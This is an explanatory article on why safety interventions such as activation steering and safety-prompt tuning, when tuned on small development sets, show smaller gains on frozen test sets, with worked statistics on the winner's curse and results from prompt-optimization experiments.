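# Why safety interventions tuned on a development set often fail on a frozen test set

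## What does it mean to tune a safety intervention and test it on a frozen set?

A safety intervention is a change to a language model, its activations, its prompt or its training that is meant to make the model behave more safely. Nearly every intervention has settings, such as how strongly to apply it and in which part of the model. Theory seldom determines these in advance, so researchers tune the intervention by trying many configurations (full choices of settings) on a small development set of example prompts and keeping the one that scores best. They then run it once on a frozen test set, a group of prompts that they put aside before tuning began. A configuration that sharply reduced harmful answers on the development set often reduces them much less on the frozen set, and sometimes not at all.

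In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) tuned a short text that follows the safety instruction in the prompt of Gemma 3 1B, a small open model. Of the 747 snapshots of the text their search produced, 65 beat the original instruction on a development set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, with the model both complying with fewer harmful requests and refusing fewer harmless ones. On a frozen set of the same size, 31 of those 65 still beat the original instruction on both measures.

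Two other searches in the same paper yielded 11 promising candidates each, and in both cases 10 of the 11 held up on the test set. But when the team applied one of those two methods to a safety instruction of 275 words instead of 32, it found 18 candidates that had looked no worse than the original on harmful requests, and 15 of them made harmful compliance worse on the test set. Shrinkage is common but not universal, and how much to expect depends on what the researchers tuned and how.

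### Steering along a direction

Many of the interventions in this literature act on a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. The model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises one layer at a time. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers per token at each. Activation steering edits these numbers while the model runs, without changing its weights.

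The most common recipe uses a difference of means. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. Collect pairs of contrasting examples. Both members of a pair share a prompt, but one response shows the behaviour in question and the other does not. For short-sightedness about rewards, the prompt might offer a quiz worth $1 now or $2 in a week, with the two choices as the two responses.
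2. Run the model on both members and record the activation at one layer, ℓ. With multiple-choice questions, the natural place to record it is the answer letter.
3. Subtract the second activation from the first in every pair and average the results over all N pairs. This gives the steering vector, $v^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-})$.
4. When the model answers a new prompt, add the vector to its activation at that layer: $h^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h^{(\ell)} + \alpha\, v^{(\ell)}$.

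The multiplier α is the steering strength. A positive value pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative one pushes it away.

The averaging leaves little to decide, but researchers still have to choose the layer and the strength. Open-ended answers have no single answer letter at which to record the activation, so Hundia and colleagues compared three options: averaging over the whole response, using its last token, or recording just before the response begins. The same strength can have different effects because activations differ in size between layers and models, so α = 2 may be a small change in one place and a large change in another. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical activation's length at that layer.

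### Steering with the top-k features

A mean difference changes thousands of numbers together, and it can pick up the topic or format of the examples along with the behaviour. A sparse autoencoder, a separate and much smaller network, allows more targeted changes. It learns to rewrite an activation as a longer list of "features", nearly all zero, and to rebuild the original activation from that list. The autoencoder in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) takes in 4,096 numbers, has 16,384 features and keeps 128 active. Individual features often respond to something a person can name, such as the wording of a refusal.

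To steer with features, a researcher scores all of them by some ranking rule and changes only the k highest-scoring ones (the top-k). "TopK" is also the name of the type of autoencoder in the example above, where it refers to the 128 active features. From here on, top-k means the features, neurons or layers that an intervention acts on.

Rules for ranking features vary a lot. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, ranked features by how closely their directions aligned with a mean-difference vector for refusal, then switched off the top k to see how much refusals would decrease. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, used two rules in one intervention. The first ranks features by how much they contribute to the opening of the model's unsteered answer, and the intervention sets the top ones to zero. The second identifies features typical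 of refusals by taking each feature's average activation on refusal answers and subtracting the larger of its averages on neutral answers and on the model's original answers to harmful prompts. The intervention adds a scaled amount to the top features by this score, but only for a fixed number of tokens at the start of the answer.

Researchers must also decide how to change the chosen features. They can zero a feature, add to it, or fix it at a set level. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) fixed the top-k "hazard" features at their average value on correctly detected cases, multiplied by 1 or 2. There is also no agreed number of features (k) to change. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) steers with one feature, the safety experiment in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses ten, and Luo and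 colleagues tried nine values from 50 to 3,200.

### What counts as safer

The main measure is usually the harmful-response rate, the share of harmful prompts on which the model does what the prompt asks. When the prompts are attacks, papers tend to call it the attack success rate. Another language model, called the judge, normally reads each response and decides whether the model complied.

A model can achieve a low harmful-response rate by refusing everything, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. Lowering one rate tends to raise the other. When Dherin and colleagues deleted the safety instruction, attack success on the test set rose from 13.8% to 26.5%, while over-refusal fell from 19.6% to 11.6%.

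The third measure is general capability, which researchers check with standard question sets such as MMLU (academic knowledge) or GSM8K (school mathematics). An intervention can reduce capability without changing the safety scores, or reduce safety with little change in capability. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering typically changed accuracy on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, by less than 5%, but made some models easier to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests).

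Strong steering can also make the model's output incoherent, which distorts the other measurements. Ding and colleagues classified every response to a harmful prompt as harmful, a coherent refusal, safe in some other way, or collapsed into gibberish. One earlier method cut the harmful rate on their prompts from 90.3% to 65.0%, but coherent refusals also fell, from 3.7% to 2.3%, and collapsed output rose from 0.3% to 19.0%. Incoherent text can also inflate the measured harmful rate. Luo and colleagues found that a judge sometimes labels such text unsafe, so they counted a response as a successful jailbreak only if it was also coherent.

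### Construction, development and frozen test

Careful researchers divide their examples into three sets. They build the intervention from the construction set, which contains contrasting pairs or whatever else the method needs. They then compare configurations on the development set, which many papers call the validation set. They don't use the frozen test set for either step. The names and sizes of the sets differ between papers. For example, the Google team's "eval" split is a development set.

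| Study | Construction | Development | Frozen test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundia and colleagues, multiple choice | 300 | 50 | 50 |
| Hundia and colleagues, open-ended | 128 | 32 | 32 |
| Raj, refusal | 275 | 92 | 91 |
| Raj, sycophancy (flattering agreement) | 900 | 300 | 300 |
| Dherin and colleagues, harmful–harmless pairs | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The sets stay small partly because good prompts are scarce. Dherin and colleagues started from a public benchmark of 100 pairs. Three sets of 33 pairs would have been too noisy, so they had a language model write 200 more in the same style.

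"Frozen" applies to the configuration as much as to the examples. If a researcher looks at the test result and then adjusts something, the test set becomes a second development set. Raj explicitly rules this out: a configuration that fails on the test set is recorded as a failure, and no replacement is chosen. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of defences against encoded attacks on models that read images, was equally strict. It developed its defences on harmful behaviours 0 to 99, then re-ran them on behaviours 100 to 199, taken in file order, with every threshold unchanged. It found no significant difference between the two halves.

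### How fast configurations multiply

Hundia and colleagues swept 22 layers and five strengths, or 110 steered runs for each behaviour on each model. Across five behaviours and three models, the multiple-choice part alone took 1,650 runs. Their study aims to find a way of choosing the layer that takes less computation. They had 50 development questions for choosing among the 110 configurations, so each question is worth two percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy on 50 questions can take only 51 values, so some configurations must tie, and something other than accuracy has to break the ties. The open-ended part used 32 development examples for the same grid, and they acknowledge that splits of this size limit the precision of any one estimate.

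That grid is small because it varies only two settings. Suppose a researcher kept the 22 layers and five strengths but steered with autoencoder features, tried the nine values of k from Luo and colleagues, and compared three ranking rules. The grid would then have 22 × 5 × 9 × 3 = 2,970 configurations. Few people run all of them. Most run some, look at the results, and then run more. The configurations they drop after a brief look also count as part of the search.

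Some tunable settings are part of the evaluation. Hundia and colleagues discarded any open-ended configuration unless more than 28 of its 32 responses were fluent. Raj accepts an intervention strength only if the plausible loss of accuracy on three capability benchmarks stays within a limit of one, three or five points. Both rules are sensible, and both were fixed by the protocol. But a researcher who tries several cut-offs and keeps the one with the best results further multiplies the number of options searched.

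### Development gain, held-out gain and overstatement

The development gain is the improvement over the unmodified model on the development set. The held-out gain is the improvement over the same model on examples not used for tuning. The overstatement is the development gain minus the held-out gain.

In an invented example, each set has 50 harmful prompts. On the development set, the unmodified model answers 20 of them harmfully (40%), and the best configuration reduces that to 11 (22%), a development gain of 18 percentage points. On the frozen set, the unmodified model again gives 20 harmful answers, but the same configuration gives 17 (34%), a held-out gain of 6 points. The overstatement is the difference between the two gains, 12 points. The intervention may well help, but its held-out gain is only a third of its development gain.

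The gain on each set needs to be measured against that set's own baseline, because two sets are rarely equally hard. In the Google study, 15.6% of harmful requests got through with the original instruction on the development set, and 13.8% on the test set. Comparing the tuned rate on one set with the untuned rate on the other would therefore misstate the gain by 1.8 percentage points.

### Three reasons for a disappointing test

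Choosing the configuration with the best development score introduces selection bias. Each score mixes the configuration's real effect with its luck on those particular prompts, and the top score out of 110 probably had good luck. Statisticians call the resulting inflation the winner's curse. Its size depends on how many configurations were compared and how noisy their scores were. People usually mean this when they say that an intervention "overfitted the development set".

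Distribution shift means that the prompts used for tuning differ in kind from those that come later. A gain on the development set may then be real but hold only for similar prompts. The single-feature steering in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* raised refusals of unsafe prompts on every dataset, but refusal rates stayed lower on WildGuard than on the rest. Shift can occur even when all the prompts come from one pool. Dherin and colleagues found that randomly dividing their 300 pairs could leave the sets as much as 5.2 points apart on attack success and 8.0 on over-refusal, before any tuning. They reshuffled the pairs until the sets matched in topic and difficulty, which makes shift an unlikely explanation for most of the 34 candidates they lost.

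The last possibility is that the test is noisy. The frozen set is also a small sample, so chance can make an intervention look worse or better than it is. In the Google study, 31 candidates survived because both of their averages moved the right way, however slightly. None of them had 95% intervals that ruled out zero on both measures. Those intervals cover only the randomness in the model's responses to the same 100 prompts of each kind. They don't account for chance in the selection of prompts. In the invented example, the whole held-out gain is three prompts out of 50. A few borderline verdicts could erase or double it, so such a result is weak evidence of either failure or success.

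## Why does the best setting on a small set look better than it is?

The winner's curse can occur even when the researcher makes no mistake and the development and test prompts are of the same kind. Its size depends on the number of configurations, the noise in their scores, and how much the configurations really differ.

### The noise in one measured gain

Suppose a researcher runs the unmodified model and one configuration of the intervention on the same n harmful prompts. A prompt scores +1 if only the unmodified model answers it harmfully, −1 if only the modified model does, and 0 if both get the same verdict. The measured gain is the average of these scores. The true gain, Δ, is the average over an unlimited number of similar prompts.

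Only discordant prompts, on which the two verdicts differ, count for anything other than zero. Let q be their share of all prompts. Squaring turns both +1 and −1 into 1, so the squared values average q. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which gives q − Δ² for one prompt. For the average over n prompts,

$$\text{variance of the measured gain} = \frac{q - \Delta^2}{n}.$$

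*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) bases its analysis on this formula. The paper studies language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set. The score is accuracy, but the same statistics apply to a harmful-response rate.

If q = 0.2, Δ = 0 and n = 50, the variance is 0.004 and the standard error, its square root, is 0.063, or 6.3 percentage points. A configuration that does nothing on average will often seem to gain or lose 6 points. Configurations that change more verdicts have noisier scores, even if the changes cancel out. At q = 0.4, the standard error is 8.9 points. Strong steering usually changes more answers than weak steering, so if neither helps, the strong setting has the better chance of scoring highest.

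### Picking the best of 16

Now suppose the researcher tries 16 configurations, none of which has any true effect. All 16 measured gains are noise, and the researcher keeps the configuration with the highest gain.

The largest of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) is on average 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 1.77 for 16. With 16 draws and a standard error of 6.3 points, the winner appears to cut harmful answers by an average of about 11 points (1.77 × 6.3) on the development set, but its average gain on held-out data is zero.

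Counting prompts shows the same thing. With q = 0.2, a configuration changes about ten of the 50 verdicts. If it has no real effect, each change is equally likely to help or hurt. An apparent gain of 12 points or more requires at least eight of the ten changes to help, which happens 5.5% of the time for a single configuration. With 16 independent configurations, there is a 59% chance that at least one shows a gain that large.

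The expected maximum grows slowly as the search gets bigger. It is about 2.5 for the 110 configurations in Hundia and colleagues' grid, and about 3.5 for the imagined grid of 2,970. If the errors are independent, going from 16 configurations to 2,970 doubles the inflation. Using four times as many prompts halves the inflation.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts described this problem long before anyone steered a language model. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered an analyst who estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, the recommended option tends to be worth less than its estimate. The related name "winner's curse" comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the value of the prize. *The Optimizer's Curse*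 cites a 1971 article by Capen, Clapp and Campbell on bidding in high-risk situations and a 1974 note by Brown on inflated revenue estimates for investment projects.

The proof is short and doesn't need a normal distribution. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets it out roughly like this:

1. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, or it wouldn't have won.
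2. The winner's true value is at most that of the truly best option.
3. So the winner's error (its estimate minus its true value) is at least as large as the truly best option's error.
4. Noise has no influence on which option is truly best, so the error for that option averages zero. The winner's error must average zero or more.

The average is above zero as soon as noise sometimes changes which option wins.

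Smith and Winkler's remedy was to pull each estimate towards what the analyst would have expected beforehand. Using these adjusted values both to choose an option and to report its value removes the curse, provided the prior expectations are right. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply those expectations. A second paper with a similar analysis came out a year later, and one of its authors recalls in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that it has had only three citations in 20 years.

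The proof also assumes unbiased estimates, and so does the usual remedy of testing the winner on fresh data. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the placement of refugees in cities so that no placement policy could beat random assignment. A common evaluation method, which uses a fitted model to predict outcomes under a different policy, still reported employment gains of around 60%. The paper also gives examples in which splitting the data doesn't help, because the prediction model has systematic errors on both halves.

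A judge model could cause a similar problem in safety research. If it regularly labels some kind of harmful answer as safe, tuning may select a configuration that produces more of those answers. The false gain will then reappear on the frozen set, which removes gains that came from luck with the development prompts but doesn't correct the judge's systematic errors.

### Errors that the candidates share

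Treating the 16 errors as independent overstates the inflation, because every configuration is tested on the same prompts and compared with the same baseline. If the unmodified model does unusually badly on these 50 prompts by chance, all 16 measured gains rise together. This shared error doesn't affect which configuration wins, and it averages zero across fresh sets of prompts. Only the part of each error specific to its configuration contributes to the winner's curse.

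Ben-Haim reproduces a small example from Smith and Winkler. Two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher one is usually an overestimate. If the errors are identical, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the chosen estimate is right on average.

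Hu and Tang measured the separate part of the error by comparing candidates directly with each other, which cancels the baseline's random error, and taking half the variance of the difference. This part made up 44–60% of the error variance in their experiments. A figure near half makes sense because the error in a measured gain is the candidate's random error minus the baseline's. If the two are unrelated and equally variable, each contributes half the variance.

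If the configurations share half the variance, the separate standard error is 6.3/√2, or 4.5 points, and the winner's average false gain falls from about 11 points to about 8. The table gives the average false gain, in percentage points, for useless configurations with q = 0.2.

| Configurations | 50 prompts, independent errors | 50 prompts, half shared | 500 prompts, independent errors | 500 prompts, half shared |
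|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 11.2 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 110 | 16.1 | 11.4 | 5.1 | 3.6 |

The figure in the bottom row is probably too high for a real steering grid. Neighbouring strengths at the same layer tend to produce similar answers, so their errors overlap by more than half, and 110 configurations act like a smaller number of independent ones. Even so, a grid of that size will likely show a false gain of several points on 50 prompts.

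### When some settings really are better

Configurations usually do differ in their true effects, and then part of the winner's lead is real. Proposition 1 in Hu and Tang's paper separates the real part from the luck. It treats the measured gain of candidate k as a sum:

$$\hat{\Delta}_k = \Delta_k + c + \eta_k$$

- $\Delta_k$ is the candidate's true gain. True gains vary around an average μ with standard deviation s, the spread of true effects.
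- $c$ is the error that all candidates share.
- $\eta_k$ is the candidate's separate error, with standard deviation $e_\eta$.

All of these are normally distributed, and the errors are independent of the true gains. The shared error moves every candidate equally, so the measured gains vary across candidates with standard deviation $\sigma_w = \sqrt{s^2 + e_\eta^2}$. The winner's expected measured lead over the average candidate is then $\sigma_w \kappa_K$, where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum from before (1.77 for 16 candidates).

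The shrinkage factor is the fraction of that lead that is real:

$$h_w^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e_\eta^2}$$

It is the share of the variation between candidates that comes from true differences. The rest of the lead is luck, which gives the proposition's formula for the expected overstatement:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured gain} - \text{true gain}] = (1 - h_w^2)\,\sigma_w\,\kappa_K + \mathbb{E}[c]$$

The last term is zero on a fresh development set, but it may not be when researchers tune in rounds on the same prompts and use each winner as the next round's baseline. The new baseline's score is already inflated by luck, which reduces every later measured gain unless the new candidates' scores are inflated by the same luck.

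The next table applies the formula to 16 candidates with a separate error of 4.5 points.

| Spread of true effects (s) | Shrinkage factor | Winner's measured lead over the average | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.9 | 0 | 7.9 |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 9.0 | 0.8 | 17.8 | 14.2 | 3.6 |

With the noise held constant, the best score is most inflated when all the settings are equally good. As the true differences between settings grow, the winner gets better and its score overstates its performance by less. Hu and Tang note that animal and plant breeders have long used the same rule, called the breeder's equation. If a farmer breeds only from the heaviest animals, their offspring will exceed the herd average by only the heritable fraction of the parents' lead.

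The shrinkage factor can also correct a reported gain, but it applies only to the winner's lead over the average candidate. Suppose the winner gained 14 points, the 16 candidates gained 4 on average, and the factor is 0.5. The lead of 10 shrinks to 5, so the corrected gain is 9 points. This figure still contains the error shared by all the candidates, because averaging over them doesn't cancel it. Hu and Tang's full formula therefore also moves the average towards the typical true effect of such candidates, which a researcher has to learn from earlier experiments.

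Both corrections become less reliable if a few candidates are disastrous. Those candidates widen the spread of measured gains, which raises the shrinkage factor, but they provide little information about how the good candidates differ, and the winner is one of the good ones. Hu and Tang found that the normal model overestimates the winner's reliability in such cases. The same could easily happen with a steering grid in which the highest strengths produce gibberish. It would be safer to drop the configurations that plainly break the model before calculating the factor.

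### Keeping only positive gains

Proposition 1 describes the best-scoring candidate whether or not it beat the baseline, but researchers rarely adopt or report an intervention unless its measured gain is positive. This is a second selection step, and it matters most when the candidates tend to be harmful.

Hu and Tang illustrate this with a single candidate whose true effect is negative and exactly one standard error in size. With the standard error of 6.3 points from above, the candidate makes the model 6.3 points worse. Its measured gain is correct on average, so the winner's curse appears only if we count just the cases where the measured gain is positive. This requires chance to add more than 6.3 points, which happens 16% of the time. In those cases chance adds an average of 1.53 standard errors, or 9.6 points, so the harmful configuration appears to improve safety by 3.3 points on average.

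The condition inflates the results of good candidates much less. If the true effect is +6.3 points, the measured gain is positive 84% of the time, and accepted results overstate the effect by 1.8 points on average. A useless candidate is in between, with an average overstatement of 5.0 points once accepted. For the first rewrites that Hu and Tang's systems accepted based on 16 examples, the model's expected overstatement was 9.0 points with the condition and 6.0 without it.

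When most candidates are harmful, scoring better than the baseline is not a strict enough test. If the errors are independent and the true effects have mean μ and spread s, the best threshold for the measured gain in a single decision is $-\mu e^2/s^2$, where e is the standard error. With an average true effect of −5 points, a spread of 5 and a standard error of 6.3, the threshold is about 8 points. Under those conditions, accepting a candidate with a measured gain of 4 points is more likely to make the model worse than better. However, the rule requires good estimates of μ and s, and thresholds based on it did not beat simple keep-if-better acceptance over Hu and Tang's complete runs.

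### An inflated score can still belong to the right setting

A researcher tuning an intervention needs to check the reported gain and the choice of setting separately, because the gain can be too high even when the chosen setting is still the best one. If every configuration's score were 10 points too high, the reported gain would be badly overstated, but the configurations would still be ranked correctly.

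In a correction to their 2006 article, Smith and Winkler (2007) report simulations of three options with equally spaced true values and independent errors. When neighbouring options were one standard error apart, picking the highest estimate found the best option 73% of the time, and the winning estimate was too high by 0.54 standard errors on average. At a spacing of two standard errors, the figures were 92% and 0.21. With a standard error of 6.3 points, the average overstatements would be 3.4 and 1.3 points, even though the choices were usually right. The original article gave much smaller overstatements, 0.22 and 0.05 standard errors, because of a mistake in the simulation.

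Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) name the two problems separately in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*. "Meta-overfitting" is the gap between the winner's score on the selection data and its true performance. "Overtuning" means that the search replaced an earlier leader with one whose true performance is worse. Meta-overfitting is necessary for overtuning but not sufficient. They reanalysed tuning runs from seven large machine-learning studies, leaving out those in which tuning barely improved test performance. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning. In about 10%, the final choice did worse on test data than the first or default configuration.

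Schneider and colleagues consider overtuning the more important problem because tuning uses scores only to rank configurations. That is reasonable for someone who only wants the best available setting. For a safety intervention, the size of the gain also matters, because a developer may rely on it when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

Both problems come from variance in the selection score. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that a score can be unbiased for every individual setting and still be a poor guide if it varies too much between samples. They tuned two hyperparameters of a classifier on 100 validation sets of 64 examples each. The chosen settings were usually good, but their validation scores were far too optimistic. With 256 examples per set, the chosen settings clustered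 more tightly around the true optimum.

Adding settings also led to worse choices of classifier. Cawley and Talbot compared the two-setting classifier with a more flexible version that had a separate scale setting for every input variable. The flexible version includes the simple one as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. On most of 13 benchmark datasets, it had the better selection score but the higher test error. On a heart-disease dataset with 13 input variables, its selection score was 37.0 against 42.6 for the simple version (lower is better), but its test error was 22.8% against 16.7%, so choosing by the inflated score meant choosing the worse classifier.

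Choosing by an inflated score does less harm when there are few settings to tune. Wainer and Cawley (2018) compared 12 algorithms on 115 datasets in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*. They picked the best algorithm once by its inflated tuning score and once by its score on data not used for tuning. Both methods chose the same algorithm 62% of the time, compared with 8% for random choice, and when they disagreed, the difference in accuracy was usually too small to matter. None of the algorithms had more than three settings.

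A developer who plans to repeat the tuning for each new model also needs to know how well the tuning procedure performs on fresh data when it is run again. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this question from which candidate looked best in one search. A frozen test of one winner gives only a loose estimate of the procedure's performance, because another development set might have produced a different winner.

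Inflated scores are also unreliable for comparing different methods. In Wainer and Cawley's study, gradient boosting ranked first of the 12 algorithms by tuning score but third by the unbiased score. It had one more setting to tune than its two closest rivals, and Wainer and Cawley suspect that this made it easier to overfit. The same can happen with safety interventions. Suppose one team tries four configurations of its method and another tries 16, neither method works, and the separate error is 4.5 points. The second method will look better by 3.3 points on average. Giving both teams the same number of configurations makes the comparison fair only if their scores are equally noisy.

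## How large is the gap when every candidate is also scored on held-out items?

Most tuning studies score only the winning configuration on held-out data, so they can't show how the other configurations would have done or how much of the winner's lead was luck. Hu and Tang's experiments, in which language models rewrite their own instructions, can show both because the researchers also scored rewrites on 600 held-out items.

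None of the tasks concerned safety. In TREC, the model sorts questions into 50 types by the kind of answer they call for. In Banking77, it sorts messages from bank customers into 77 categories. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems. The selection problem carries over to safety interventions, because in both cases the loop picks the best of many candidates on a few items with right-or-wrong verdicts. The number of points lost may differ, because the noise and the real differences between candidates vary from task to task. Fixed rules scored the answers, so these experiments also lack the errors that a judge model would add.

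### How the loop worked

Each run followed the same steps:

1. The model starts with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question."
2. It sees the current instruction, a description of the task and four items it got wrong, and writes four new versions of the instruction.
3. It answers the development items with each version. The best-scoring version replaces the current instruction if it scores higher.
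4. The loop repeats this for 20 generations, with the same development items each time.

A full run therefore tries up to 80 rewrites, comparable to the 110 configurations in Hundia and colleagues' steering grid. Unlike those configurations, later rewrites build on the best earlier ones.

In some runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on the held-out items, including the rejected ones. The first rewrite often helped. On TREC, 75–100% of first-generation rewrites beat the one-sentence instruction. After that, only 4–39% of rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace, and on average they lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Larger models' rewrites were not much better.

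They then simulated smaller development sets by choosing each generation's winner on some of the 600 items and measuring its lead on the rest. When they used 16 items to choose the winner, between 1% and 51% of its lead over the average candidate remained on the held-out items, depending on the model and task. The shrinkage factor from the previous section predicted this share to within 6.4 percentage points on average, across nine settings and set sizes from 8 to 256.

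### The pre-registered results

The main study used two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. A dated plan fixed five hypotheses before the first run. Each combination of model, task and development set size had eight runs. The wrong answers shown to the model came from a separate pool, so the size of the development set affected only the scoring.

The table gives averages in percentage points. The gap is the final instruction's development score minus its held-out accuracy. The held-out gain is the improvement in held-out accuracy over the starting instruction.

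| Model and task | Gap, 16 items | Gap, 64 | Gap, 256 | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 64 | Held-out gain, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

Final development scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. This gap differs slightly from the overstatement of the improvement, because the starting instruction can also score unusually high or low on a small set. On Banking77 with 16 items, the development score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6, so the improvement was overstated by 13.1 points.

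The hypothesis that the gap would shrink with more items had the most support. The gap shrank by about 15 points in three settings, and all three reductions were statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. On Banking77 it shrank by 10.5 points, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058).

The other four hypotheses did worse:

- Larger development sets were supposed to produce larger held-out gains. They did on TREC, for both models, but not on GSM8K, where the difference was 1.6 points with a standard error of 2.2.
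- Loops with 16 items were supposed to make Banking77 accuracy worse, as earlier exploratory runs had suggested. Only four of the eight runs lost accuracy, and the average loss was negligible.
- Two hypotheses held that stricter rules for accepting a rewrite would beat simply keeping whatever scored better. Both rules finished slightly behind.

A large gap can occur whether or not the tuning worked. With 16 items, the TREC loops made a real gain of about 14 points, although their final scores were about 17 points too high. On Banking77, the scores were inflated by a similar amount, but there was no real gain. The development score alone was not enough to tell the two cases apart. When a 14-billion-parameter model wrote better rewrites for the 1.5B model, TREC gains rose to 26–33 points, but the gap with 16 items was still 22 points.

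Most of these runs began with a very poor instruction. In a follow-up with the newer Qwen3.5-4B, Hu and Tang restarted the loop from an instruction that an earlier run had already improved. This is closer to safety work, which usually starts with a model that already refuses many harmful requests. With 16 items, the development gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the held-out gains were −1.5 and 0.2. With 256 items, the development gains were 6.0 and 3.6, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0. These averages cover eight runs per condition. Hu and Tang added four of the eight after seeing the first four, so they treat the combined significance tests as exploratory.

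### Two prompt optimizers

The same overstatement appeared in two widely used tools for improving prompts. GEPA uses a language model to analyze failures and propose new instructions, keeps a pool of the promising ones, and returns the one with the best development score. MIPROv2 writes all its candidate instructions at the start and then searches among them, so it more closely resembles a steering sweep. Hu and Tang ran both on Qwen3.5-4B, five times per condition. The GEPA figures below are for a budget of 1,000 scored answers.

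| Optimizer and task | Development gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Development gain, 256 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 items, GEPA's development gain on TREC was twice its real gain. On Banking77, the development scores of the instructions MIPROv2 returned implied a gain of 5 points, but those instructions were on average 1.6 points worse than the starting instruction (standard error 0.9).

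A larger development set doubled MIPROv2's real gain on TREC but made no clear difference to GEPA's. With a smaller set, each candidate takes fewer answers to score, so GEPA can try many more candidates. After 2,250 scored answers, its pool held 91 candidates when the development set had 16 items and 9 when it had 256. Trying more candidates apparently made up for the noisier scores, but it also gave more of them a chance to score well by luck. GEPA's overstatement with small sets was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the formula predicts, probably because candidates must already have done well to enter the pool.

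Sixteen items is fewer than most GEPA users would choose. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) gives 20 to 100 as the usual range and uses 24. With 64 items, the overstatement in Hu and Tang's GEPA runs was still 4 to 5 points on all three tasks. These overstatements are in the scores that GEPA uses to choose a prompt, whereas the gains published in the original GEPA paper come from separate test sets.

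### Why stricter acceptance rules did not help

If luck lets bad rewrites through, demanding stronger evidence should help. Hu and Tang tested three stricter rules in the main study:

- McNemar's test accepts the best rewrite only if it wins significantly more of the discordant items than it loses.
- Select-then-confirm chooses a rewrite on half of the development set and accepts it only if it also beats the current instruction on the other half.
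- The pilot-calibrated gate uses earlier runs to estimate how good rewrites usually are, and accepts one only if its expected true effect is positive.

A stricter acceptance rule did help for single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, the average keep-if-better decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average decision by the pilot-calibrated gate raised it by 0.28 points. The gate did better mostly because it accepted fewer rewrites, in 8% of decisions compared with 44% for keep-if-better. More than half of the rewrites accepted under each rule were harmful.

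The advantage disappeared over whole runs. With 16 items, the pilot-calibrated gate finished 2.1 points behind keep-if-better (standard error 1.1), and select-then-confirm finished 1.6 behind (standard error 1.2). McNemar's test did much worse on TREC, losing 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger.

This is partly because a strict rule also rejects real improvements. Sixteen items rarely provide strong evidence, and select-then-confirm leaves only eight for selecting and eight for confirming. In the eight runs of the 1.5B model on TREC, McNemar's test accepted two rewrites in total, while keep-if-better accepted 22. The gate also depended on the accuracy of its pilot estimates. For GSM8K, these came from a single earlier run, and the gate finished 5.7 points behind on that task.

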